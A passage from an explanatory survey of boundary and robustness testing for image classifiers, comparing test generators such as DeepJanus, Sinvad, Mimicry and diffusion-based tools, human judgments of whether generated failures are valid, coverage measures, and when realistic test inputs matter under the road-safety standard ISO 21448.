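For a digit, eval is the softmax share of the correct class minus the largest share of any other class. It is positive when the classifier is right and negative when it is wrong. The table shows a pair made from a 5, with invented shares.

| Stage | m₁: share for 5, best rival | eval(m₁) | m₂: share for 5, best rival | eval(m₂) | f₂ |
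|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the first change | 0.92, 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.75, 0.20 | 0.55 | 0.484 |
| Close to the frontier | 0.92, 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.50, 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.044 |
| On the frontier | 0.92, 0.04 | 0.88 | 0.44, 0.51 | −0.07 | −1 |
| Both images wrong | 0.40, 0.55 | −0.15 | 0.44, 0.51 | −0.07 | 0.0105 |

In the third row, the classifier gets only m₂ wrong, so the pair is on the frontier and has the best possible score. If further changes make the classifier get m₁ wrong too, the score gets worse again, because the product of two negative numbers is positive. Every frontier pair scores −1, however confident the mistake, so the score suits a test of where a classifier starts to fail rather than how badly it can fail.

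To keep the results diverse, the archive adds a new frontier pair if it is more than 4 units from every archived pair. If it is closer than that to one of them, only the pair with the more similar images stays. A lower threshold would give a more detailed frontier with many near-duplicates. Because the archive is built for variety, both images in a pair can drift far from the original digit, as long as the classifier gets one right and the other wrong. The archive therefore doesn't consist of the smallest changes that fool the classifier.

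### What people saw in the failures

Riccio and Tonella trained two classifiers of the same design on the MNIST training images, changing only the learning rate, which controls how much each training step adjusts the network. The classifier trained at a rate of 1 reached a test accuracy of 99.11%, and the one trained at 0.001 reached 84.34%.

They then ran DeepJanus on both classifiers for all ten digits and took the misclassified image from 90 pairs per classifier, nine for each digit. To include both mild and severe distortions, they sorted the images by distance from a plain digit in a computer font and sampled across the whole range. Twenty crowdworkers each named the digit in nine of these images and rated their confidence from −2 ("not at all") to 2 ("very confident"). They also had to pass an easy check question. Only one worker judged each image, and it counted as valid if that worker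 named the digit it was made from.

| Classifier | Failures read as the original digit | Failures read as another digit | Mean confidence, original digit | Mean confidence, another digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99.11% accurate | 69 | 21 | 0.46 | −0.10 |
| 84.34% accurate | 82 | 8 | 1.52 | −0.88 |

People misread 23% of the good classifier's failures and 9% of the poor one's, a difference that is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.014). Their confidence ratings differed even more clearly. When people read the images correctly, their average rating was midway between "quite confident" and "very confident" for the poor classifier's failures, and midway between "borderline" and "quite confident" for the good classifier's.

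A second survey compared the failures directly. Two people looked at each pair of images, one from each classifier, and chose the digit that was easier to recognise. Both chose the poor classifier's failure in 77 cases and the good classifier's in 4, and they disagreed in 19. (Ten surveys with nine real comparisons each should give 90 pairs, not 100. The counts may include the ten attention checks, but removing those would leave the result just as lopsided.)

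A better classifier fails on digits that are harder for people to read, but people still read 69 of its 90 failures (77%) correctly. It therefore doesn't fail only where people also fail. By Riccio and Tonella's standard, even the 99.11% classifier has many real deficiencies.

The figure of 69 is somewhat too high if validity requires a confident label. The ratings for those images average 0.46, with a standard deviation of 1.26, which is possible only if at least 14 of the 69 judges answered "borderline" or lower. Judges therefore confidently read at most 55 of the 90 images (61%) as the original digit, so the strict definition weakens the result but does not reverse it.

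As in the variMNIST experiment, people had no "not a digit" option, so some of the 69 correct answers may be lucky guesses about scribbles. Some of the 21 misread images may also have become clear examples of another digit. If a 5 has turned into an obvious 6, a classifier that labels it 6 has made no mistake. The low average confidence for those 21 images suggests that this was uncommon, though a few may still have been clear.

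Because each image had only one judge, the study also can't distinguish ambiguous digits from careless answers. An image halfway between a 3 and a 5 counts as valid or invalid depending on who judged it. This adds noise to both rows of the table, but it doesn't obviously favour either classifier.

### The same test on roads

Riccio and Tonella also ran DeepJanus on a simulated car, where the claim held almost perfectly. A neural network steers the car by turning each camera image into a steering angle. Each road is a smooth curve through control points, which DeepJanus moves just as it moves the points of a digit. For roads, eval is half the lane's width minus the car's greatest distance from the lane's centre during the drive, so it becomes negative when the car leaves the lane.

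The poor network learned from drives on a single wavy road, and the good one learned from a larger set that included 30 varied roads. Riccio and Tonella counted a road as valid if its bends met the 47-foot highway guideline, in keeping with a safety standard under which engineers show that unsafe situations are implausible. Only 1 of the 142 roads on the good network's frontier was valid, and it met the guideline by less than five inches. For the poor network, 56 of 229 (24%) were valid.

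These figures don't show that the good network fails only where people would. The tightest bend in the good network's invalid roads had a radius of about 37 feet on average. Taking such a bend at 15 miles per hour requires about 0.4 g of sideways acceleration, compared with 0.32 g at the guideline's limit, and ordinary tyres can manage that on dry asphalt. Nobody tried to drive these roads, although Riccio and Tonella describe them as much harder or even impossible to drive. People only looked at pairs of roads and said which seemed easier. They judged the poor network's road easier in 79 cases and the good network's in 9, and disagreed in 12.

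Much of the contrast between 1 road in 142 and 69 digits in 90 may therefore come from how the two tests define valid inputs. The road guideline excludes bends that a careful driver could probably handle, while the digit survey included anything that one person could identify. A similarly cautious rule for digits, such as requiring every loop to be properly open or closed, would make many of the good classifier's failures invalid.

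### Failures depend on how the image changes

The result for digits also depends on how DeepJanus changes the images. Riccio and Tonella compared it with DLFuzz, an earlier program that started from the same digits but altered their pixels directly. The failing images from DLFuzz look like blurred, noisy copies of the originals. They measured the size of each frontier by its radius, the average distance of the failing images from the plain font digit.

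| Program | Radius, good classifier | Radius, poor classifier |
|---|---|---|
| DeepJanus | 10.60 | 10.33 |
| DLFuzz | 9.89 | 9.98 |

With DeepJanus, the good classifier had the larger radius, and the difference was consistent over ten runs. But the difference was only about 3%, even though the poor classifier makes nearly 18 times as many test errors. Pixel distance seems to be a poor substitute for asking people, who saw a large difference between the two sets of images. With DLFuzz, the difference in radius could be due to chance, so its pixel changes didn't even indicate which classifier was better.

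A study of larger networks, *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026), supports the same conclusion. It tested networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes such as dogs and ships. For each of 100 photographs, the researchers looked for the smallest pixel change that altered the network's answer, then the smallest such change at right angles to the first, and so on. For networks with ordinary training, the changes became noticeable only after more than 50 directions. An accurate network therefore fails on images that look untouched to people, and there are many ways to make such images.

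Paiton and colleagues also found that the training method affected the distance to these failures much more than the network's design or test accuracy did. Adversarial training, which uses deliberately altered images, pushed the failures further away. So if testers may change pixels freely, even the comparative version of the claim is doubtful, because a more accurate classifier need not fail any later than a less accurate one. Riccio and Tonella would reply that such images are unlikely to reach a real system. That is a fair reason to study pen strokes, but it limits the claim to failures under a chosen kind of change.

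### Later boundary-testing tools

DeepJanus needs a hand-built model of the input, such as strokes for a digit or control points for a road. No comparable model exists for a photograph of a dog. Later tools can test classifiers of photographs because they use generative networks, which learn from examples how to produce images.

Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2024), in *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, describe one such tool, Mimicry. It first generates an image of a chosen class, say a 5, and runs the classifier on it. If the classifier's second choice is 6, Mimicry generates a 6 and blends the two. The generator represents each image as several layers of numbers, with overall shape in the first layers and colour in the last. Mimicry blends every layer separately:

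w′ = κ w₀ + (1 − κ) w_g

Here w₀ is the layer for the 5, w_g is the layer for the 6, and κ is the weight of the 5. An evolutionary search looks for weights that make the classifier give the two digits nearly equal shares.

Weißl and colleagues compared Mimicry with DeepJanus on a much larger network than the 2020 study used. For each dataset, about 20 people judged ten images per tool. They could select every class they recognised, or "Not applicable". This fixes two weaknesses of the 2020 study, which had a single judge and no "Not applicable" option, but ten images is a small sample. The table gives the shares of judgments for some datasets. SVHN contains photographed house numbers, and the ImageNet test used ten classes of fish and birds.

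| Dataset | Tool | Original class | Rival class | Any class on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | DeepJanus | 69% | 9% | 83% |
| MNIST | Mimicry | 46% | 42% | 97% |
| SVHN | DeepJanus | 33% | 8% | 79% |
| SVHN | Mimicry | 24% | 33% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10 | Mimicry | 47% | 9% | 80% |
| ImageNet | Mimicry | 19% | 6% | 71% |

The first row is close to the 2020 result, in which people read 77% of the good classifier's failures as the original digit. The second row is more surprising because it comes from the same classifier. People are almost evenly divided when Mimicry blends two digits until the classifier is undecided, but they mostly still see the original digit when DeepJanus bends its strokes. A tester's conclusion about whether the classifier becomes unsure just where people do could therefore depend on which tool they used.

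On ImageNet, people rarely saw the original or the rival class. Among those who recognised anything, most named one of the other fish or birds. Blending two animals doesn't necessarily produce a recognisable halfway animal, so these images are weak evidence about whether the classifier and people fail on the same inputs.

Weißl and colleagues looked for images on which the classifier was undecided, and it still labelled some of them correctly. All of these percentages therefore describe images near the decision boundary, not only failures.

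*Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* avoids this problem by showing its two assessors only images that had changed the classifier's answer. It builds on Mimicry and varies a setting ψ that pulls each generated image towards the generator's average:

w′ = w̄ + ψ(w − w̄)

Setting ψ = 1 leaves the image unchanged. At ψ = 0.6, the image's code keeps 60% of its distance from the average w̄, which makes the image more typical and usually easier to read. The assessors accepted 11 of 25 MNIST failures as valid examples of the original digit at ψ = 1, and 20 of 25 at ψ = 0.6, for the same classifier. For a larger network on CIFAR-10, they accepted between 13 and 17 of 25, depending on the setting. The numbers are small, but the share of readable failures clearly depends on the generator as well as the classifier. Readers therefore can't use percentages from two studies to rank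 their classifiers unless both studies used the same tool with the same settings.

Newer generators cover more tasks. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) uses diffusion models to produce tests for ImageNet photographs, facial attributes and driving scenes. But nobody seems to have repeated the central 2020 comparison at this scale, by testing a good and a poor version of the same large network and asking people to judge the inputs that each version gets wrong.

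### Do larger models fail where people do?

Other kinds of tests show that larger image models still fail on pictures people can recognize. In *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026) start from a plain caption such as "a photo of a dragonfly". A language model proposes additions to the caption, an image generator draws the results, and an object detector discards pictures in which it doesn't detect the dragonfly. They keep the picture that a fairly weak classifier does worst on, then repeat the process with another addition. After three rounds, the dragonfly might be perched on a porcelain teacup and surrounded by tiny planets.

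Four ImageNet classifiers averaged 77% accuracy after one round, 49.5% after two and 24% after three. Plain generated pictures lowered accuracy by at most about 1%, so the artificial look of the images doesn't explain the decline. Adversarial training didn't help either.

However, some of the pictures no longer showed their object. Sivakumar and colleagues asked seven people about 699 images and found 79, roughly 15% of those the detector would have accepted, in which people didn't see the object. The share could be higher among the images that the program keeps, because a classifier is very likely to fail on a picture with no visible dragonfly. Some pictures also contain a second object that might be on the classifier's list, in which case its answer isn't plainly wrong. Even so, invalid pictures would have to be several times more common to explain a fall to 24%.

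A more direct test of the claim is to give people and models the same difficult images and compare their mistakes. Researchers do this with error consistency, κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement), where two observers agree on an image if both get it right or both get it wrong. Suppose a person and a model each get 80 of 100 images right. If their mistakes are unrelated, they should agree on 68 images. If they are both right on 70 and both wrong on 10, they agree on 80, and κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38. The person can then read half of the 20 images on which the model fails. If the model failed only where the person did, κ would be 1.

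*LAION-C* (2025), a test with heavily distorted images, found values between 0.15 and 0.45 for models trained on huge collections of web images. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) reanalysed 52 networks from an earlier study and confirmed that people's mistakes match other people's better than any network's do. The uncertainty was too large to say which networks were most like people.

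Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, sorted distorted photographs by how much they reduced people's accuracy. People still did better than chance in 54 of 65 conditions. Of the models tested, recent designs that learn from images and text together matched people's mistakes most consistently. No model matched people's mistakes nearly as closely as people matched each other's, although models typically beat people on the undistorted photographs. A classifier can therefore be more accurate than people overall and still fail on many images that people find easy.

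Some evidence on the other side comes from tasks in which the image may not contain the answer. *When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) reports 823 skin images that every tested model misclassified, when chance would produce about three at most. Either shared training data or images that are ambiguous to everybody could cause this. The researchers brought in dermatologists to separate the two explanations, and their subtitle refers to intrinsic ambiguity. Similarly, Wei and colleagues found that generated photographs divided people more easily than generated digits, on which people mostly agree. Handwritten digits may therefore be an unusually unfavourable case for the claim, since people can read them even when they are heavily distorted.

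Current general-purpose models differ from people even in which types of question they get wrong most often. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) compared people with 18 models on short questions written to make models fail. The models got 98% of the mathematical and algorithmic questions right but only 83% of the visual ones, while people did best on the visual questions and worst on the mathematical ones. Reading text in images and counting objects were among the hardest tasks for the models and among the easiest for people.

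## How many automatically generated test images are invalid?

A test generator is a program that produces images meant to make a classifier fail. It typically starts from an image whose class the tester knows, such as a 5, and changes it until the classifier gives a different answer. The generator then records a failure. This record is misleading if the changed image no longer shows a digit, or if it now shows a different digit, which the classifier may have read correctly.

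Most test generators assume that a modified image keeps its class, a property known as label preservation. Checking this would require a person to look at every image. In a 2022 study, Riccio and Tonella had people look at 1,080 recorded failures from five generators. The judges agreed that 9% of the images were invalid, but they confirmed only about half of the 1,080 as real misclassifications.

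### Three ways to make a test image

The simplest generators change pixels directly. DeepXplore covers part of the image with a patch of random pixels, makes the whole image lighter or darker, or brightens random squares. DLFuzz adds faint noise. These changes rarely turn one digit into another, because they don't redraw the strokes, but they can add up until nobody can see the digit. DeepXplore's lighting change turned some images almost completely white or black. Riccio and Tonella note that these programs at most limit the size of each step, not the total distance from the starting image.

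Other generators search the latent space of a generative model. Sinvad encodes an image with a variational autoencoder, which is trained to decode nearby codes into similar images. It adds random numbers to single coordinates of the code, decodes the results, and keeps those that bring the classifier closer to a mistake. Feature Perturbations instead alters values inside the first layers of a GAN, a network trained to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

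Images generated from a latent space usually look plausible, but a small step in that space can change a 5 into a 6. The search can also reach regions where the decoder produces nonsense. Feature Perturbations offers some protection by keeping its values within the range seen in training, but Sinvad has no such limit.

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) explain in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike* that they built Sinvad to avoid searching over raw pixels because that produced images that looked like static. They also collected 18,000 ratings from more than 500 people on 800 images meant to confuse a network. People were more likely to see two classes in Sinvad's images than in those from other methods, and took longer to judge them. Kang and colleagues count this as a success because it suggests that Sinvad searches among meaningful images. Under the strict definition, however, an image that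 looks like two classes is outside the validity domain.

The remaining approach is to edit a structured description of the image, as DeepJanus does with the curves of a digit's outline. The results depend on how well the description fits the images. Riccio and Tonella used the same description for the photographed house numbers in SVHN, but the resulting black-and-white shapes looked little like the photographs. They found no workable description for a photograph of a pizza.

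### What people saw in the recorded failures

Riccio and Tonella collected 100 failures from each generator on MNIST and 100 on SVHN, all starting from images of a 5. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, they collected 20 per generator, all starting from images of pizza. DeepJanus could not be included in the ImageNet test.

Two of the 220 crowdworkers judged each image. For digits, they could name a class or reject the image. For ImageNet, they chose between "Another real-world object", "No real-world objects", pizza and the classifier's answer. An image counted as valid if both workers gave it some class, and as invalid if both rejected it. Riccio and Tonella left out images if the workers disagreed about validity.

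In the table, "valid" is the share of the remaining images that both workers accepted, and "kept" is the share of valid images that still showed the original class.

| Generator | MNIST: valid | MNIST: kept | SVHN: valid | SVHN: kept | ImageNet: valid | ImageNet: kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
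| Sinvad | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

These percentages leave out disputed images, so they make the images look better than they were. The following totals convert the percentages back into numbers of images. A confirmed failure is a valid image that kept its class.

| Dataset | Recorded failures | Valid | Invalid | Disputed | Confirmed failures |
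|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 459 | 19 | 22 | 362 |
| SVHN | 500 | 296 | 70 | 134 | 114 |
| ImageNet | 80 | 64 | 6 | 10 | 61 |
| All | 1,080 | 819 | 95 | 166 | 537 |

The share of invalid images therefore depends on whether the 166 disputed ones count as invalid. If one person sees a 5 and another sees no digit, people can't confidently give the image a class, so it is invalid under the strict definition. Including the disputed images raises the invalid share from 9% to 24%, and on SVHN from 14% to 41%. Even these figures may be too low, because the survey's count was closer to the broad definition and treated images as valid when the two workers read them as different digits.

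The larger problem was valid images that had not kept their class. There were 282 of these among the 819 valid images, about three times the number of images that both workers rejected. Some of the 282 were presumably ambiguous rather than clear examples of another class, but the published figures don't separate the two.

SVHN was by far the hardest dataset. Its images are small and blurry, and some include part of a neighbouring digit. This may help explain DLFuzz's odd result there, since faint noise seems unlikely to turn half of the 5s into something else. People may also have misread some of the original photographs. Riccio and Tonella give no figure for unaltered SVHN images, so it is unclear how much of the loss is due to the generators. The ImageNet results are better, but they come from only 20 images per generator and a single starting class.

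### Six real failures in a hundred

Sinvad's results on SVHN show that a list of failures can be misleading. Of the 100 failures it recorded, the two workers agreed about the validity of 74 and accepted 67 of those as house numbers. Only 9% of the 67 were still 5s, which leaves about six confirmed misclassifications. A tester who skimmed the images would probably notice nothing wrong, because most of them look like real house numbers. In one example, the 5 has become a 1.

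DeepJanus did even worse on SVHN, with about four confirmed failures in 100, but the problem was easier to spot because both workers rejected 30 of its images outright.

The low figure for Sinvad makes more sense given that a generator counts a failure whenever the classifier's label differs from the original digit. Suppose a generator makes 1,000 readable variations of a 5, and 100 of them have turned into other digits. A classifier with 99% accuracy mislabels about 9 of the 900 remaining 5s. It also labels nearly all of the 100 changed digits as something other than 5, usually correctly. The generator records about 109 failures, of which only about 9, or 8%, are real.

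With a classifier that is 90% accurate, the same images would give 90 real failures out of 190 reported, or 47%. So a more accurate classifier gives a larger share of false reports, even with the same generator. Actual generators search for failures instead of sampling at random. This could make the problem worse, because turning the 5 into another digit is an easy way to change a good classifier's answer.

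Riccio and Tonella recommend building checks into the generators to ensure that images keep their labels. They also suggest having a generative model produce a new image, a validator check it, and a pixel-based generator then make only imperceptible changes to it. This would give testers new images with little risk that the search for a failure changes their class, although somebody would still have to confirm each new image's class at the start.

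### How invalid images inflate coverage

Testers don't only count failures. In ordinary software, they also measure coverage, the share of a program's instructions that their tests have run. Low coverage is a warning that parts of the program remain untested. A neural network runs essentially the same calculation for every image, so researchers count its neurons instead. Each neuron is a small unit that outputs a number, and the standard measure is:

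neuron coverage = (neurons whose output exceeds a threshold for at least one test) / (all neurons)

DeepXplore and DLFuzz both try to increase neuron coverage while they look for failures. Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2021), in *Distribution-Aware Testing of Neural Networks Using Generative Models*, tested whether invalid images distort it. One of their examples is a digit classifier with 52 neurons:

| DeepXplore images | Neurons activated | Coverage |
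|---|---|---|
| 100 valid images | 36 | 69% |
| 100 invalid images | 35 | 67% |
| Both together | 42 | 81% |

The invalid images raise coverage by six neurons, so the tests look more thorough although the tester has learned nothing more about how the classifier handles digits. But when Dola and colleagues did the same with DLFuzz, the invalid images activated 23 neurons, all of which the valid images had already activated, so coverage did not rise.

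This is less of a problem in ordinary software, which typically sends invalid input to separate error-handling code, so a tester can see which part of the program that input covered. A neural network has no such division, so a digit classifier processes an image of a shoe with the same neurons as an image of a 5.

More detailed measures have the same weakness. One records each neuron's lowest and highest output during training, divides that range into 100 bins, and counts how many bins the tests reach. Another counts neurons that the tests push above or below their training range, which almost by definition gives unfamiliar images higher scores.

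Dola and colleagues compared valid and invalid images across eight networks, three generators and four coverage measures. The invalid images scored at least as high as the valid ones in 72% of the 96 comparisons. That figure is inflated because a third of the comparisons involve the generator DeepConcolic, which produced no valid images. In the other 64, going by the published scores, invalid images did at least as well about 59% of the time. Most of those cases come from DeepXplore, which in some settings produced mostly invalid images, and a larger set of images can reach more neurons simply because it is larger. The example above avoids this problem by using 100 images of each kind.

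A bigger caveat is that Dola and colleagues used a program to decide which images were invalid. It estimated how likely each image was under the training data, and rejected 42% of the generated images on average. For three of the four MNIST networks, it rejected between 36% and 46% of DLFuzz's digits, whereas people in Riccio and Tonella's study accepted nearly all of the MNIST digits that DLFuzz generated. So their results show that out-of-distribution images can inflate coverage. Images that people can't read would probably do the same, but Dola and colleagues did not test this.

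Dola and colleagues then changed DeepXplore's search to look for images that were misclassified and also had a high estimated likelihood. This produced more than five times as many valid images on MNIST and 1.6 times as many on SVHN. However, they used the same program to guide the search and to check whether the images were valid, so the improvement may be smaller by human standards.

### Have better image generators solved the problem?

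None of the generators in the 2022 study used a diffusion model. *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation* (Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) compared variational autoencoders, GANs and a diffusion model, Stable Diffusion, under the same search procedure. Riccio worked on both studies.

For each starting image, their program makes 25 random variations of its code z:

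z′ = z + δε

Here ε is random noise and δ sets the size of the step. Like DeepJanus, the program scores each decoded image by the classifier's share for the correct class minus its largest share for any other class. It combines and alters the best candidates for up to 250 rounds, doubles δ when the score stops improving, and returns the first image the classifier misclassifies. It also keeps every code within the range seen in training, which Sinvad did not do.

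Two people judged each image, and 364 people took part in total. The table shows how many of the recorded failures were valid and kept their class when the program used its larger starting step.

| Task | Autoencoder | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
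| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Altogether, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 failures (33%), compared with 165 of 440 (38%) for the two latent-space generators in the 2022 study. The tasks and classifiers differ, but there is no sign that newer generative models had solved the problem by 2024. SVHN was again the worst case, with 27 of 244 failures confirmed.

The diffusion model was clearly the best for photographs and the worst for digits. Maryam and colleagues suggest that it struggled on MNIST because its original training used colour pictures. The autoencoder's respectable rates for ImageNet are less useful than they look, because the classifier recognised only 14 of its 100 teddy bears before the search even began. (Maryam and colleagues write that the diffusion model kept up to 32 times more labels than the GAN on CIFAR-10. Their own counts are 37 and 5, which is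 32 more images, or about seven times as many.)

They found no clear evidence that larger steps make images less valid. That conclusion is fair for the results as a whole, since the share of valid teddy bear images rose for all three models. But on SVHN and CIFAR-10, the share of valid images fell in four of six cases, in one from 53% to 31%, so testers can't safely assume that large steps are harmless.

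In *GIFTbench* (2026), Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues released this system as a tool with a web interface, where users can upload their own classifier. The tool reports how many starting images led to a misclassification before anyone has checked the generated images. In their demonstration, the GAN produced failures for 9 of 10 starting images of pizza. In the earlier benchmark, people had confirmed 36 of 87 failures for the same model, class and step size. At that rate, about four of the nine would be confirmed. Maryam and colleagues warn users that only validated images give reliable evidence about a classifier.

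Keeping the generator closer to typical examples can produce more usable images. *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* tests a setting, ψ, that pulls images towards the generator's average. On MNIST, the program needed about 46 starting codes per confirmed failure without the pull, 23 at ψ = 0.6, and 11 when it adjusted ψ separately for each code. At ψ = 0.6, the accepted images were about a fifth less varied, so a tester may find more real failures but fewer kinds of them. The benefit also depended on the dataset. People accepted at least 88% of the Fashion-MNIST clothing images at every setting, which left little to improve, but they never accepted more than 68% of the CIFAR-10 images.

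*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* describes a method, HyNeA, that penalises change directly. It leaves a diffusion model as it is and attaches a trainable copy of some of its layers, which adjusts the image as it forms. For each test image, HyNeA trains this copy to reduce a loss:

L = d(A, B) + H

Here d(A, B) is the pixel distance between the original image A and the new image B, and H is the cross-entropy between the classifier's output and a chosen wrong class. The distance term makes HyNeA less likely to replace the object with another one, because that would usually change many pixels.

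On ten ImageNet classes, people still saw the original object in 79% of cases for HyNeA, 46% for GIFTbench and 29% for Mimicry. They were unsure in 2.5% of cases for HyNeA and 7.5% for each of the others. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and they agreed with each other only moderately.

The figure for GIFTbench is especially unreliable because it comes from four images and covers only two of the ten classes. In the larger benchmark, people had confirmed 68% of the diffusion model's teddy bear and pizza failures at the larger step. The survey also named the original class and asked whether it was present, so someone who has just read "pizza" may see one in a picture they would otherwise have called a trifle.

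## Why should test inputs be realistic, and when should they not be?

A tester can generate a perfectly readable digit that the classifier gets wrong and still have found nothing that matters to users, because no such digit may ever reach the system. The main argument for realistic tests, which use only inputs that could plausibly arise in use, comes from counting the mistakes that users will see:

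expected mistakes = N × (f₁e₁ + f₂e₂ + f₃e₃ + …)

Here N is the number of inputs, f is each kind's share of them, and e is the classifier's error rate on that kind. The table applies this to a million digits from paper forms, with invented rates.

| Kind of input | Share | Number | Error rate | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary digits | 99.9% | 999,000 | 0.5% | 4,995 |
| Digits in very faint pencil | 0.1% | 1,000 | 20% | 200 |
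| Digits with random white squares | 0% | 0 | 90% | 0 |

A test generator could produce thousands of failures with white squares, and none of them would affect users. The faint pencil digits cause 200 mistakes, although they make up only a thousandth of the inputs. Even so, lowering the error rate on ordinary digits from 0.5% to 0.4% would prevent 999 mistakes, about five times as many as eliminating every mistake on faint pencil digits.

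The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, which is often wrong. If people write drug doses in faint pencil and each misread dose does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary mistake, those 200 errors outweigh the other 4,995. Testers can account for this by multiplying the number of mistakes on each kind of input by the harm each mistake does. A kind of input that never occurs still adds nothing to the total, however harmful a mistake on it would be.

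A realistic test set doesn't need realistic proportions. Suppose 0.1% of digits are written in faint pencil and a classifier misreads 20% of those. A random sample of 10,000 digits would contain about ten faint ones and two errors among them, too few to estimate the error rate on faint digits. It makes more sense to collect 1,000 faint digits, measure the error rate on those, and multiply it by 0.1% to get their contribution to the overall error rate.

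Developers can also act on realistic failures. If a classifier misreads faint digits, they can collect more of them for training, adjust the scanner, or ask people to use a pen. They could also retrain the classifier on white squares, but Riccio and Tonella warn that fixing very unlikely or impossible cases might not make a system more reliable.

### What the road-safety standard requires

ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, is based on similar reasoning. It deals with hazards that arise when nothing in a driving system has broken but the system still misjudges the situation. According to Riccio and Tonella's summary, engineers should identify unsafe situations and either demonstrate that they are "sufficiently implausible" or, if they are plausible, take countermeasures.

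They were citing the first version, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2019). Its overview sorts driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are safe. Developers have to argue that the unsafe scenarios, known and unknown, are few enough and unlikely enough to be met for the remaining risk to be acceptable. This is a stricter demand than plausibility, because a situation that is implausible on any one trip can still happen every week across a million cars.

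The current edition, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers every level of driving automation, whereas the 2019 version was mainly for driver assistance. It defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, much like the formula above with costs added. One of its examples of an acceptable level of risk is a number of kilometres per accident, which developers derive from traffic statistics. ISO began studying a working draft of the next edition in July 2026.

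The standard requires developers to consider some hazards outside the conditions they designed for, so they can't eliminate a hazard just by narrowing the validity domain. For example, a driver might switch on a motorway function in a city, where the car then fails to react to a stop sign. ISO classifies this as misuse, but developers must still consider misuse that they can reasonably foresee. Similarly, if a car can't handle an uncommon road sign because the specification omitted it, that omission is itself a safety problem.

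### A picture can look unreal and still be valid

Realism and validity are separate properties. An animal classifier should recognise the digitally altered dog from Riccio and Tonella's footnote, however unreal it looks. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction formally in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They regard the images in a dataset as a small part of all the images that people can label, partly because dataset makers clean their data and partly because some recognisable images never occur naturally.

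Whether an image looks natural is also a separate question from whether the system is likely to receive it. The altered dog is a realistic input for an app that sorts phone pictures, since people do edit photographs of their dogs. A flawless photograph of a pizza looks natural, but it isn't a realistic input for a program that reads scanned forms. Testers who ask judges whether an image looks real may therefore learn little about whether the system will ever receive it.

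### When unrealistic tests are worth running

The calculation above assumes that each kind of input arrives at a rate that doesn't depend on the classifier. That assumption fails if somebody is trying to cause mistakes. A person who finds one picture that gets past a filter for banned images can send it a thousand times, however strange it looks. A kind of input that never appeared last year can then become common within a day.

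This is a good reason to test strange images when somebody can choose the input and would gain from a mistake. But inputs that an attacker would plausibly send are realistic by the definition used here, and testers still have to consider what the attacker can do. Somebody filling in a paper form controls the ink, but not the exact value of each pixel after scanning. Attackers also have simpler methods than adding faint noise. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) points out that they can fool a classifier by rotating or shifting an image, or by trying a variety of pictures until it gets one wrong. ISO leaves attacks on vehicles to a separate standard, which is reasonable because past frequencies are a poor guide to what an attacker will do next.

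Accidents also produce strange inputs, such as when ice covers a camera or a clerk uploads the wrong file. Suppose 0.2% of the million boxes on the forms contain only a crossed-out scribble. A digit classifier that can't refuse gets all 2,000 of them wrong, ten times the number of mistakes from faint pencil. These inputs are invalid but realistic, so they belong in a realistic test, with refusal as the correct answer.

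To test whether a system refuses properly, testers have to include some invalid inputs. Images of shoes and static are easy to produce and make a sensible first check, even if they never occur in use. However, a digit classifier that rejects every shoe may still classify a scribble as a 7, so passing this check is only weak evidence that it will reject the invalid inputs that do occur. Testers should also report refusals separately from misread digits, because a combined failure count doesn't show whether the classifier needs more training or a better way of refusing.

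A harder objection to answer is that testers usually judge realism by past data, and conditions change. Suppose a kind of input is missing from 10,000 past forms. If its true share were 0.03%, the chance of seeing none would be (1 − 0.0003)^10,000, or about 5%. So the past forms can't rule out a share just below 0.03%, which would mean almost 300 of these inputs in the next million, assuming those forms resemble the past ones. If the organisation starts printing its forms on grey paper, the old data no longer limit how common these inputs could be.

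Testers can partly deal with this by asking people who know what is about to change and by continuing to check after release. ISO includes long-term vehicle tests before release and incident monitoring afterwards, because some unsafe scenarios will be unknown at the start. Neither method guarantees that testers will think of everything, so it seems wise to spend some effort on readable inputs that nobody has seen yet, even if they look unrealistic, as the grey paper would have a year earlier.

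### Why researchers limit the size of a change

Many researchers avoid judging realism by starting from a real image and allowing only small changes to it. They assume that a small enough change keeps the label. To make "small" precise, they measure the change with a norm, a formula that turns all the pixel differences into one number. With pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and Δ standing for the list of differences, three norms are common:

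- ‖Δ‖₀ is the number of pixels that change.
- ‖Δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared differences.
- ‖Δ‖∞ is the largest change to any one pixel.

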